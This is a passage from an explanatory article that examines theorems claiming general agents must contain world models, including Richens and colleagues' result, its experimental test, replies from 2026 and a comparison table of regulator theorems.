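At a depth of 1 the formula sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues show that no method could set one, because an agent that is perfect at goals concerning only the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if every action in some state has the same effect, all choices are equally good whether that effect has a probability of 1% or 99%.

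The theorem applies only to agents that can take on many multi-step goals, which also excludes a thermostat. Someone can set a thermostat to 18 or 20 °C, but can't set it to let the room cool below 15 °C exactly three times and then reach 22 °C. Its failure rate for nearly all multi-step goals is 100%, and at that rate the formula again sets no limit.

The kind of goal matters too. Choosing between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven" is nearly the same as betting on the ramp's reliability, so it isn't surprising that an agent good at such choices reveals how reliable the ramp is. A delivery robot might deliver parcels very well without ever facing such a choice. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small number of these goals, and that other sets of goals would probably work too. They give a second method that uses simpler sequences, but its questions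 still compare a run of successes with a run of failures.

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the model takes. The agent's choices contain all the necessary information, but Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem does rule out an agent with this range of abilities whose choices don't depend on how its environment works.

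### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount, and then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Training steps | Average error at depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
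| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training helped a great deal. Deeper goals mainly helped the well-trained agents, and hardly at all beyond a depth of about 100. The method worked even though none of the agents met the theorem's conditions, since each failed completely at some goals.

However, these errors need to be compared with a baseline. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If the reported errors are averages over all 20, as the paper's description suggests, always guessing zero would give an average error of 0.05. That is smaller than any of the errors at depth 10, but larger than the smallest errors at greater depths.

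The agents in this test also planned with an explicit model that they had learned in training. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model when an agent has one. It doesn't test the more interesting prediction, that agents trained without an explicit model still acquire an internal model.

### Replies from 2026

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but requires a failure rate below 50%. The ramp example shows why. A robot that chose a button by tossing a coin, and then did its best, would succeed half the time. That is at least half of the best possible probability, so its failure rate on these goals is no more than 50%, yet we could learn nothing about the ramp from its choice of button. Cifuentes also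 extends the result to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, and shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

A second reply, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), questions whether real agents can meet the theorem's conditions. It considers agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state, and proves that unless such an agent is perfect, no upper limit below 100% on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. This undermines the idea that we can make the model as accurate as we like by considering ever deeper goals, though it doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum depth. The result is less damaging for agents with a memory, which can keep track of how far through a sequence they have got.

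Lu and colleagues propose to test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success depends on that transition alone. An agent might then have a reliable model of logging in to a website but not of the rest of the site. Their limit on the error is

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}$$

If the agent is perfect, this limit shrinks faster with depth than the earlier one. But with a failure rate of 10% and a probability of one-half, it is 0.037 at a depth of 100 and never falls below 0.031, however deep the goals are. The procedure for certifying a transition also takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment that somebody already understands.

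Two other papers look for the model in the agent's memory instead of its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier proofs tell the agent which task or environment it faces. Without that information, the agent can learn about its situation only from experience, so whatever it knows about it must be in its memory. This result is closer to what Wentworth wanted to prove. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent that does well on average at certain families of tasks must have an internal state that supports predictions. Average performance is a more realistic standard than success at every task. But the tasks are predictions about the results of actions, so the choice of tasks again accounts for part of the conclusion.

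### The theorems compared

| Theorem | What counts as success | What "model" means | Main assumptions | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | as little uncertainty as possible about the outcome | one response to each state | the regulator can respond directly to the state | the simplest optimal regulators, even if they always miss the goal |
| Wentworth's repair | the best possible expected utility | a stored state for each set of probabilities | information arrives before the task, tasks vary enough, and the regulator stores as little as it can | regulators that prepare for many tasks |
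| Francis and Wonham | no lasting error, even if the controlled system changes slightly | a copy of the process that generates the disturbance | a linear, unchanging system and a known class of disturbances | the heater with an integrator, but not the ordinary thermostat |
| Baltieri and colleagues | reaching the target states from any start and staying there | a simplified system that stays in step with the full one | the controller runs on its own once it has succeeded | self-correcting clocks, but not controllers that must keep responding |
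| Virgo and colleagues | at least one starting point from which the system never leaves the good set | beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent | no randomness, and time in steps | every such regulator, including the doorstop |
| Ruffini | a simpler record with the regulator than without it | information shared by the descriptions of regulator and world | no randomness, and shorter programs are more probable | any regulator and world, but the result is only a probability |
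| Richens and colleagues | a limited failure rate for all goals up to some depth | estimates of the environment's probabilities, recoverable from the agent's choices | a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment, and an agent that doesn't choose at random | agents that can pursue many multi-step goals |
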